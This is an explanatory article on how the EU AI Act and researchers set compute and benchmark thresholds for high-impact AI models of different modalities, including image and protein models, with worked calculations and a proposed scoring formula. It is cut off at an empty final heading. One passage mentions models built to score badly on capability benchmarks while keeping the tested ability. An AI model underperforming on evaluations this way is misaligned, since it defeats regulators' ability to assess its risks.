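# High-impact capability thresholds for different kinds of AI model, from text and images to biological sequences

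## Background: how rules single out the most capable models

Several governments have put, or tried to put, extra duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, reporting serious incidents and guarding the model against theft. They have mostly identified these models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set thresholds of 10^26 for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

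Most of what researchers know about how computation relates to ability comes from language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. But developers also train models that turn a sentence into a picture or video clip, and models that read and write protein and genome sequences. A protein model can be the best in the world at its task after a training run that would be small for a chatbot. A computation threshold chosen for chatbots would then miss it, and one low enough to include it would also cover many unremarkable chatbots. This is why some proposals set a separate threshold for each kind of data.

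### Terms

A modality is a kind of data that a model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio, video or DNA sequences. A model can take in one modality and produce another, as a text-to-image generator does.

The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, in force since August 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". A model trained only to spot faulty components on a production line does not qualify, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The EU's extra duties apply only to general-purpose models, however much computation was used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding account of how the Commission will apply the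 law, give the example of a model trained only to play chess. Training it took 10^24 operations, which is a large amount, but the model is not general-purpose.

A biological sequence model is trained mainly on DNA, RNA or protein sequences to predict their properties or generate new ones. Many of these models work much like language models. A protein is a chain built from twenty standard kinds of amino acid, and DNA is a chain built from four kinds of nucleotide. Either can be written as a string with one letter per unit, and the model learns by guessing hidden or upcoming letters. It is not obvious whether such a model is "general-purpose", because it may handle dozens of tasks in biology and be useless for anything else.

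### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Heim and Koessler warn against confusing this total with the speed of a chip in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). One Nvidia A100, a processor widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate it would take roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25, which is why developers run thousands of chips at once.

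For the dense transformer, a common design of language model, a short formula gives a usable estimate before training even starts:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces that developers cut the training data into, which in text are usually words or parts of words. "Dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

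Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU figure. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below it. One would expect the two versions to have similar abilities. The European Commission also accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, about five times the gap between the two totals.

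The compute estimate depends only on the product of a model's size and the amount of its training data. One of the Commission's worked examples is a language model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 operations. Another has 3.8 billion parameters but only 3.3 trillion tokens, and comes to 7.5 × 10^22, so the smaller model used nearly twice as much compute.

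Image generators often have other designs, and for these a developer can calculate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips actually reached. The Commission does this for an image generator with a billion parameters and 200,000 chip-hours of training. Assuming 300 trillion operations a second per chip and 50% utilisation, it gets about 10^23 operations.

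This arithmetic works for any modality, but what the result means depends on the modality, because a token is a different thing in each. In a language model it is a piece of a word, in many image models a small square patch, in a protein model usually one amino acid, and in a DNA model often one nucleotide. Three nucleotides code for each amino acid, so a protein of 300 amino acids is 300 tokens for a protein model, while the DNA that codes for it is 900 tokens for a model that reads one nucleotide at a time. With equal parameters, the DNA model needs three times the compute to process the same protein once, but that is no reason to think it has learned three times as much. Nucleotides and pieces of English words don't even have a fixed conversion rate. If a chatbot and a genome model each took 10^24 operations to train, we can therefore conclude very little about which is more capable.

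### Three kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is a set amount of compute used to train a model. Regulators use it as an indirect measure of the resulting model's capabilities, which are what they care about.

A benchmark threshold is a cutoff score on one or more standard tests, such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge. A score is direct evidence of performance, but only on the questions in the test. Each test also suits only the modalities it was designed for, so MMLU cannot be used to assess an image generator.

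A model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold when it can do or enable a specified harm, such as giving an amateur real help towards a biological weapon, regardless of how it ranks against other models. AI companies have built safety policies around roughly this kind of threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal about who should get access to which models, lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, each with capability levels that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on deployment. Regulators have instead used training compute as a proxy for capability.

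It also matters whether a threshold is relative or absolute. A relative threshold requires a model to match the best existing models, while an absolute one requires it to be able to do a particular thing, regardless of what other models can do.

The EU's legal standard is relative. The extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission connects systemic risk with the most advanced models "at any given point in time". Heim and Koessler also read the definition as a moving one. They argue that if legislators had meant the best models of a particular date, they would have named the date for legal certainty. Dangerous-capability thresholds, by contrast, are absolute. A benchmark threshold is relative if the pass mark is the current leader's score, and absolute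 if it is a fixed score chosen because of what a model with that score can do.

The best video generator in the world is above a relative line for video, almost by definition. If it gives no help to anyone who wants to make a weapon, it is below an absolute line set at giving such help. A chatbot that led the field two years ago, but that dozens of newer models now beat, has dropped below the relative line. If it can walk an amateur through a hazardous laboratory procedure, it is still above the absolute line, because the amateur can use it however many better chatbots there are.

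EU law uses a fixed number of operations as a proxy for a relative standard, but the number stays the same as training runs grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) started from an estimate of about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 operations in April 2025 and projected between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028 (a 90% interval, with a median of 165). For a moving threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, their median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

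The exact counts are uncertain because Kumar and Manning fitted their trends to data from 2017 to 2023, and their database holds only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low. The difference in shape between the two forecasts is more reliable. A fixed threshold that nobody updates gradually stops singling out the most capable models and covers every model above a certain size. A moving threshold avoids this, but someone has to choose which models it tracks. If it tracked the largest training run of any kind, it would rise with language models, and protein models would fall further below it every year.

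### The case for compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, Heim and Koessler defend counting operations as a way to decide which models get a closer look. They think these counts generally should not determine which safety measures those models finally need.

Rules use training compute to single out models mainly because it tracks capability. Experiments have found regularities, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute increases. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on actual tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures do more harm because more people will come to depend on it.

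Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, because training runs cost millions of dollars and they plan them carefully. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions, such as protection against theft, while the run is under way. A company that rents out chips can verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the training data or the model's design. Because compute costs money, small developers mostly stay out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, using a chip rental price that they call rather optimistic.

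They concede that capability tests come closer to measuring risk than compute does, but a model can't be tested before it exists. Slight changes in a prompt's wording can also shift the results a lot, and failing to find an ability does not prove its absence. Developers can also game the tests by building a model that scores badly on a benchmark but keeps the ability it was meant to detect. They have less reason to reduce compute to avoid a threshold, since with the same methods this yields a worse model. So they put a compute threshold first, to find the models worth examining, and then capability thresholds, to decide what happens to those models. EU law allows something similar. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider above the compute threshold may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold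 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs.

The link to capability is the most important part of this case and also the most disputed. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, because it correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, and all three correlations are imperfect. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires. Improvements made after the main training run also raise capability, by up to the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute according to estimates Heim and Koessler cite. They still recommend counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total compute. This is probably the part of their argument that has become most outdated since 2024, because developers now use much more compute in later stages of training.

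The claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade has also weakened. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes four ways, drawn from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training-compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse components of existing models, expand an existing model, or have the finished model use more compute for each answer. The paper still keeps the thresholds as a pre-screen at the training stage, which is close to the modest role Heim and Koessler had in mind. It denies only that they govern what happens after training.

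The defence also has a gap concerning modality, which neither objection covers. Heim and Koessler hold the model's architecture and training algorithm fixed when they explain why less compute means less capability. That makes compute a reasonable way to rank language models against one another, but gives no reason to think it can rank a language model against a protein model. For a specialised domain, they propose asking whether more compute reliably increases risk and how many developers could afford to exceed the threshold. If a great many could, a separate compute threshold might be unworkable even where the scaling laws hold.

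## The EU AI Act's criterion for each modality

The EU AI Act mentions thresholds for separate modalities only once, in Annex XIII, which lists criteria for the European Commission to weigh when it considers designating a particular model as posing systemic risk. The Act's main rule on systemic risk does not distinguish between modalities. The annex fits poorly with that rule, and this limits its use for image generators and protein models.

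### Two routes to the extra duties

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The word "recorded" suggests documented results, such as published test scores, rather than abilities a model might later turn out to have.

Article 51(1) sets out two routes based on this definition. Point (a), as given in *Article 51* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, covers any general-purpose model that has high-impact capabilities, as shown by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". This route needs no official decision. The provider (the company or body that puts the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Article 52(1) applies this duty to all models that meet point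 (a), not only those above 10^25 operations.

Under point (b), the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in point (a). It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include modality.

Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model of any modality is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut this presumption under Article 52(2) by showing that the model does not pose systemic risks. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) point out that this is difficult before training. They suggest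 that a provider could compare the planned model's architecture or function with those of existing models.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. It does not presume that a model below that threshold lacks them, so that model's status depends on how the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is interpreted.

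Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. The Commission largely judges for itself when a change is necessary, which weakens the duty. It makes these changes through delegated acts, which it adopts alone under a power granted by the legislators. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block such an act within three months.

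Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but paragraph 1 contains no number. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission could add a second compute threshold, such as one for image generators, or could only change the existing one. The Commission's power to supplement benchmarks seems a safer basis for a test specific to one modality.

The legislators explained their reasoning in recital 111, which is reproduced in full on the Future of Life Institute's page *Recital 111*. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that have no binding force, but courts use them to interpret the Act's articles. This one describes training compute as one of several relevant approximations of capability and 10^25 as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. Its list of what counts towards the total includes generating synthetic data, which is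 training data produced by another model. Erben and colleagues would exclude most synthetic data, because many models can reuse the same dataset and an auditor can hardly tell which model generated it, but they acknowledge that the recital includes it. Whether synthetic data counts could matter for image generators, since their developers often use another model to write captions for the training pictures.

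Under recital 111, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality", of capabilities and of the associated systemic risk. A benchmark for a single modality would have difficulty meeting this standard on its own. A test of picture quality can predict how well a model draws but very little about its generality, and a test of protein design predicts even less. The recital can't override the annex, but it is good evidence that the legislators mainly had broadly capable models in mind.

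### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII has seven points:

- (a) the number of parameters
- (b) the quality or size of the dataset
- (c) training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- (d) modalities and types of input and output
- (e) benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
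- (f) reach in the EU market, with a presumption of high impact at 10,000 registered business users
- (g) the number of registered end users

The annex doesn't assign weights or minimum scores to its criteria. Recital 111 calls for an overall assessment, so a model could score low on points (a) to (c) and still qualify because of what it can do or how many businesses use it.

Point (d) begins with "the input and output modalities of the model", and gives text to text, text to image and "multi-modality" as examples. A modality here is a pairing of input with output rather than a single kind of data, so text-to-image and image-to-text would be separate categories. "Multi-modality" fits awkwardly in this list because it is unclear whether the Commission should compare a chatbot that also generates images with other multimodal models, with dedicated image generators or with both. The annex also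 does not state whether handling more modalities counts in favour of designation, though it presumably does, since a model with more kinds of input and output can usually do more things.

The next phrase, "the state of the art thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities for each modality", implies that such thresholds exist or will exist, but it gives no one the job of setting them. It also does not specify the unit, so a threshold for images could be an amount of compute, a benchmark score or something else.

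"State of the art" also has two possible meanings. It may describe how the thresholds are set, in which case the Commission should use the best method science currently offers, and that method might produce an absolute threshold tied to a particular harm. Or it may describe the level of the thresholds, in which case a model meets the threshold for its modality by performing as well as the current leading models. The second meaning is closer to Article 51(3), under which thresholds have to "reflect the state of the art", but the grammar allows either.

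Point (d) ends with "the specific type of inputs and outputs (e.g. biological sequences)", which is a finer distinction than modality. A model that reads and writes DNA as letters could be classed as text-to-text, and this wording lets the Commission treat it differently from a chatbot. The annex gives no reason for choosing biology as the example, though it was probably concern about misuse. Read strictly, the phrase about thresholds applies only to "each modality", so the Commission has to take biological sequences into account, but the annex does not clearly require a threshold for them.

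### Most advanced among which models?

The definition of high-impact capabilities does not specify which models to compare. "Most advanced" could mean the leaders among all general-purpose models, which in practice are the strongest chatbots and the multimodal models built around them. It could also mean the leaders within each modality, in which case an image generator would be compared with other image generators.

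Suppose a developer used 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU figure, to train a general-purpose image generator that wins most public comparisons with its rivals.

On the all-models reading, this generator does not have high-impact capabilities, because it can do almost none of what the leading chatbots can, such as writing software, working through scientific problems and using other programs. Its developer therefore has no duty to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the generator for having an equivalent impact, and the annex makes this fairly easy if it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. But that designation would be based on the generator's reach, so the tenth-best image generator could be designated just as easily if it had as many business users.

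The definition does not specify whether to compare "capabilities" together or one at a time. Many leading chatbots also produce images, so a dedicated image generator that draws better than they do exceeds one of the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. If exceeding one capability were enough, the all-models reading would give nearly the same result as the same-modality reading for every modality that chatbots handle. Comparing capabilities together seems more natural, since otherwise a small model that led the field in a single skill would count as one of the most advanced models.

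If models are compared only with others of the same modality, the generator qualifies almost by definition. Its developer would have to notify the Commission and take on the other extra duties, even though the model used a tenth of the compute that triggers the presumption. The developer may not know about these duties, because there is no official ranking of image generators and the leading model can change within weeks. The number of models covered would also depend on how finely the Commission divided the field. Image generation, image editing, video, speech and music each have a leader, and "match or exceed" also covers close rivals.

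Some of these leading models would pose little systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as risk that is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the Union market, through a model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The best music generator, for example, does not obviously pose such a risk. However, Article 51(1) makes high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification and has no separate test of risk.

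A video generator above the line shows the difference from the other side:

| Model | All-models reading | Same-modality reading |
|---|---|---|
| Best image generator, 10^24 operations | No duty to notify; designation possible for equivalent capabilities or impact | High-impact capabilities; duty to notify |
| Tenth-best image generator, 10^24 operations | Same position as the best | Probably no high-impact capabilities |
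| Best video generator, 2 × 10^25 operations | Presumption applies; good arguments for rebuttal | Presumption applies; rebuttal difficult |

The main argument for the same-modality reading is that point (d) refers to thresholds for determining high-impact capabilities "for each modality", which would be odd wording if every model had to match the best chatbots. There is also a practical argument that convincing fake pictures can do damage across a whole society, whether or not another model is better at programming.

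On the other hand, the definition in Article 3(64) doesn't mention modality, and recital 111 calls for predictors of generality. Annex XIII also applies only to designation. It lists what the Commission considers when assessing equivalence, so it seems a weak basis for changing the meaning of "most advanced" in point (a), under which providers must classify their own models.

These provisions can probably be reconciled by treating each modality's threshold as a point of equivalence, because designation requires capabilities or an impact *equivalent* to those of the most advanced models. The threshold for images would then be the level at which an image generator matters as much as a leading chatbot, and the best existing generator might be above or below it. This reading keeps the plain meaning of the definition and still gives point (d) a purpose. It also leaves the Commission with a hard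 measurement problem, because no benchmark converts skill at drawing into skill at programming. The Commission would have to compare consequences, such as how much harm each model could cause, which would shift the test from ranking models towards assessing what they can do.

### Whether a DNA or protein model can qualify

Meeting the criteria in Annex XIII does not make a specialised model general-purpose, so before designating a model trained only on DNA or proteins, the European Commission would have to show that it is general enough to fall under the Act's definition. Such a model does not meet the Commission's indicative test, which requires more than 10^23 operations and an output of language, images or video.

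There is a reasonable case that some of these models qualify anyway. The definition does not mention language, and its references to large amounts of data and self-supervision fit many biological sequence models, which learn by predicting parts of the data itself. Researchers can use one protein model to judge whether a mutation is harmful, help predict a protein's shape and propose new enzymes. To a biochemist, these tasks may be as different as translation and summarising are to a chatbot user. Other developers also build protein models into their own tools, which fits the definition's reference to integration into downstream systems.

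The annex's wording may support the view that a model specialised in biology can be general-purpose. Biological sequences are its only example of a specific type of input or output, and lawyers usually assume that words in a statute have a purpose. The example might seem pointless if such a model could never be general-purpose. Systemic risk also expressly includes harm to public health, which is the main worry about these models.

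Annex XIII's mention of biological sequences as an example would serve a purpose even if the Act never covered models that handle only sequences. A chatbot that also reads and writes protein sequences is clearly general-purpose, and the annex would make that ability a reason to examine the chatbot more closely. The example is therefore weak evidence that the Act covers pure sequence models.

The phrase "wide range of distinct tasks" is a further obstacle, because all of a protein model's tasks concern one class of molecule. The Commission excludes a chess model however much compute was used to train it. A protein model is much more versatile than a chess model but much narrower than a chatbot. Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and many biological models come from universities and research institutes.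 It is far from clear whether the exemption still holds once a drug company uses such a model commercially, since drug discovery is itself a form of research.

The case against designation looks stronger than the case for it when a model takes in and produces only biological sequences, but it weakens as models become broader. A model that takes a request in ordinary English and returns a protein would be hard to dismiss as narrow, even though its output is not language, an image or a video.

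Even if a protein model were general enough, it would typically have far fewer users than a popular chatbot, so points (f) and (g) of the annex would rarely help. The Commission would have to rely on what the model can do, and the ambiguity about "most advanced" would matter again. Being the best protein model is enough on the same-modality reading, but on the all-models reading the Commission would need evidence that skill with proteins has consequences comparable to those of a leading chatbot's abilities.

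The scientific panel could start such a case with a qualified alert. The panel has 60 members and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

### Where to put the compute line

The JRC's study of training compute is about the presumption in Article 51(2). It is one of six studies from a pool of 15 outside experts who worked with the JRC and the Commission's AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025. Its conclusions are the authors' own, not the Commission's.

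Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because algorithms keep improving. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, based on how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and how much more efficient algorithms have become. In their detailed chapter on the threshold, they tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body.

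Their main reason for raising the threshold is that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and the regulator can properly evaluate only a limited number. They were very unsure how many models it would cover, with projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranging from 25 to 2,007. They add that a capability can become less dangerous over time as society develops defences, some of which may use AI. A low threshold also imposes costs on research institutions and smaller developers.

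Erben and colleagues estimate that the compute used in training runs grew four to five times a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate the largest runs grow tenfold in roughly a year and a half, so a threshold raised once to 10^26 would soon have the same problem as the present one. A threshold that started at 10^25 when the Act came into force in August 2024 and rose at this rate would have reached between 2 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26 by October 2026. This only extrapolates the earlier trend, but it suggests that frequent reviews matter more than the exact new number.

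The reason for lowering the compute threshold is efficiency. If developers can reach the same capability with less compute, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold. Further training after the main run can have a similar effect while using little compute. In one experiment that the study cites, researchers raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. If developers could improve general ability with so little compute, by working on old base models instead of training larger ones, a compute threshold would stop working. Erben and colleagues saw no sign of that in 2025, and they note that small models improved in this way still lack the flexibility of large ones.

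They would lower the threshold only as a last resort. As capabilities spread to smaller models, a threshold low enough to catch them would also cover many old models, and the regulator might need an extra condition, such as a cut-off by date of development, to exclude those. They also believe compute has been growing faster than efficiency, though they admit the measurements are poor. Their argument for raising the threshold is convincing for the purpose they chose, which is to find the current leaders. Someone who wanted to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability would conclude from the same trends that the threshold should be lowered.

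They also considered a threshold that moves automatically with the largest known training run, like the one in Kumar and Manning's forecast. However, developers could not be sure in advance whether their models would exceed it, and a leading company could influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose about its own runs.

The study contains little about modality. Its main evidence that compute predicts performance is a comparison of 231 language models, which leaves the same gap as Heim and Koessler's defence of compute. A list of the 10 to 20 largest training runs would probably consist almost entirely of language models and multimodal models built around them. The image generator trained with 10^24 operations used a tenth of the compute set by the present threshold, and a hundredth of what the new one would set. Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss some models,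 because the Commission can still designate a model that falls below it. Their proposal would therefore make the Commission rely more on the Annex XIII criteria, especially for models that don't primarily produce language.

### The position in October 2026

The threshold is still 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, contains the original figure and marks no amendment. No delegated act appears to have changed it since then, and there appears to be no threshold for any single modality.

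Legislators amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. None of its 43 numbered points alters Article 51, Article 52 or Annex XIII. The regulation restates the Commission's delegated powers, including the power to amend the thresholds and a separate power, in Article 52(4), to update the criteria of Annex XIII. Both powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission can therefore still change the thresholds or the criteria without new legislation.

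The regulation did make a significant change for image generators by adding a prohibition. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if that is their purpose or if they lack adequate safeguards against such foreseeable use. The ban applies regardless of the compute behind the system or the quality of its images, so legislators did not need to decide which image generators are the most advanced to address this harm.

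Both governments and experts have pushed to change the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

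An internal Commission note from early 2026 lists the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the systemic-risk criteria among the items to set aside, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether setting the criteria aside ruled out adopting them in 2026. "Systemic-risk criteria" probably means an update of Annex XIII, which could explain what the per-modality thresholds are. If so, the Commission is postponing that update while prioritising a review that, if it follows the JRC study, would leave more image and biological models to be assessed under Annex XIII's unexplained criteria.

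Meanwhile, the Commission has begun to enforce the existing rules. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients.

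Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. That is fewer than two people per model if there are 20 models, the upper end of the JRC study's range, and about one person for every three models if there are 100. The amending regulation requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

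## A proposed benchmark formula for language models

Under Article 51(1), benchmarks can show that a model has high-impact capabilities, but the EU AI Act specifies no benchmark or score. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a formula that would supply both. Their study belongs to the same JRC series as the one on training compute. They combine a model's results on several standard benchmarks into one score and compare it with that of a reference model, an existing model whose score serves as the threshold. They leave the choice of reference model to the regulator and don't assess whether the method would be a suitable tool under Article 51.

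### Why one number could be enough

A single number can stand for a model's capabilities only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) checked this with 77 language models from 21 families, each a set of models that a developer builds to the same recipe in different sizes. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability.

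They used principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise many correlated measurements with a few numbers. Suppose each model is a point on a chart, with its mathematics score on one axis and its programming score on the other. If models that are good at mathematics are usually good at programming too, the points form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's position along it is a single number that retains most of the information in the two scores. The same method works with more tests, each of which adds a dimension to the cloud.

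In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first was roughly a weighted average of all the tests, and they interpret it as general capability. The second put more weight on mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflected programming.

They also found that within each family this general score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

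capability score ≈ θ × log(training compute) + ν

Within one model family, each doubling of compute adds about the same amount to the score. The values of θ and ν differ between families, so two families can get quite different scores from equal compute. Ruan and colleagues call these relationships observational scaling laws because researchers can derive them from the published results of existing models without training new ones.

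If one developer has better training data than another, its models will score higher for the same number of operations. A compute threshold doesn't reflect that difference, which is a good reason to prefer test scores when comparing developers. Test scores can also be used for models whose developers keep their compute secret.

However, the 77 models range from very weak to fairly strong, and a wide range makes a general factor look more dominant. Similarly, height and weight correlate much more closely among people of all ages than among professional basketball players. Regulators have to set their threshold near the top of the range, where the first component would probably explain less of the variation.

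### From test scores to a formula

Hobbhahn and colleagues built their example from 33 language models and four benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro is a revised version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. It covers fourteen academic fields, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU-Pro*.
- GPQA-diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that evaluates models, explains that experts answered these questions correctly while at most one in three non-experts did.
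- MATH-level-5 consists of the 1,324 hardest test problems in a collection from American mathematics competitions, as described in Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*.
- HumanEval asks for short computer programs, which automatic tests then check.

They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Next they standardised each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores would not dominate for that reason alone. Principal component analysis of this table gives one number per benchmark for the first component. Dividing each of these by the spread of its column turns them into weights for the original scores, and a constant takes care of the means. The result is:

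score = 2.60 × P + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × M + 1.98 × H − 5.25

P, G, M and H are the model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, written as fractions, so 77.5% is 0.775. A model with average results on all four benchmarks scores zero, and one with perfect results scores 4.90. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as their reference model, which puts the threshold at 0.99. They call this choice arbitrary and say OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025.

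Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is above the threshold:

2.015 + 1.834 + 1.302 + 1.859 − 5.25 = 1.760

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is below it:

1.903 + 1.174 + 1.040 + 1.641 − 5.25 = 0.508

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score with rounded weights | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
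| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

More than half of the gap between Claude and Llama comes from GPQA-diamond. The published scores use unrounded weights, so they differ slightly from scores calculated with rounded weights. With rounded weights, GPT-4o falls just short of the threshold that it defines, so a legal version of the formula would need to specify the number of decimal places.

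Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. If the reference model were o1-preview, which scores 2.79, only two would qualify. The formula ranks the models, but the choice of reference model determines how many would count as having high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to legal, policy and risk considerations.

The table is presented as a mock example with known failures. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models of early 2025, is third from last because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a much older and weaker model, scores 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. The mathematics score is almost certainly an error or one of the few missing values that were filled in statistically. Such rows affect the means and spreads, and therefore the weights, so the published numbers are not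 fit to use as they stand.

In this table, the first component explains 69% of the variation, the second 18% and the third 6%. With four standardised benchmarks, the first component always explains at least 25%, even if the benchmarks are uncorrelated. So 69% is substantial, though lower than in Ruan and colleagues' data.

All four benchmarks contribute almost equally once they are on the same scale, with shares between 23% and 26%. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also offer a simpler version, in which the score is close to a plain average. A plain average gives GPT-4o 0.638, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.710 and Llama 3.1 405B 0.593, and it puts the same nine models at or above the threshold. It is much easier to explain to a court or a small developer. The statistics are then mainly a check that averaging these tests makes sense.

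### Tests in stages

The full basket that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adds two benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source programs, and MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering. Both are expensive to run, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose using subsets of each and testing in stages, with weaker models skipping most of the tasks.

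A developer would start with MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, the procedure ends and the model does not count as having high-impact capabilities. Otherwise the developer runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the minimum scores are 40% and 45%. If the model passes this stage, the developer runs the remaining tests and calculates a combined score. The percentages are illustrative.

In the example table, 19 of the 33 models would drop out after MMLU-Pro. Llama 3.1 405B passes that stage with 73.2%, then gets 35.9% on GPQA-diamond and 45.2% on MATH-level-5. The wording leaves it unclear whether a model drops out if it misses either of the two minimums or only if it misses both. Llama would be below the threshold under both readings, but the choice of reading could change the result for another model.

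### How stable the ranking is

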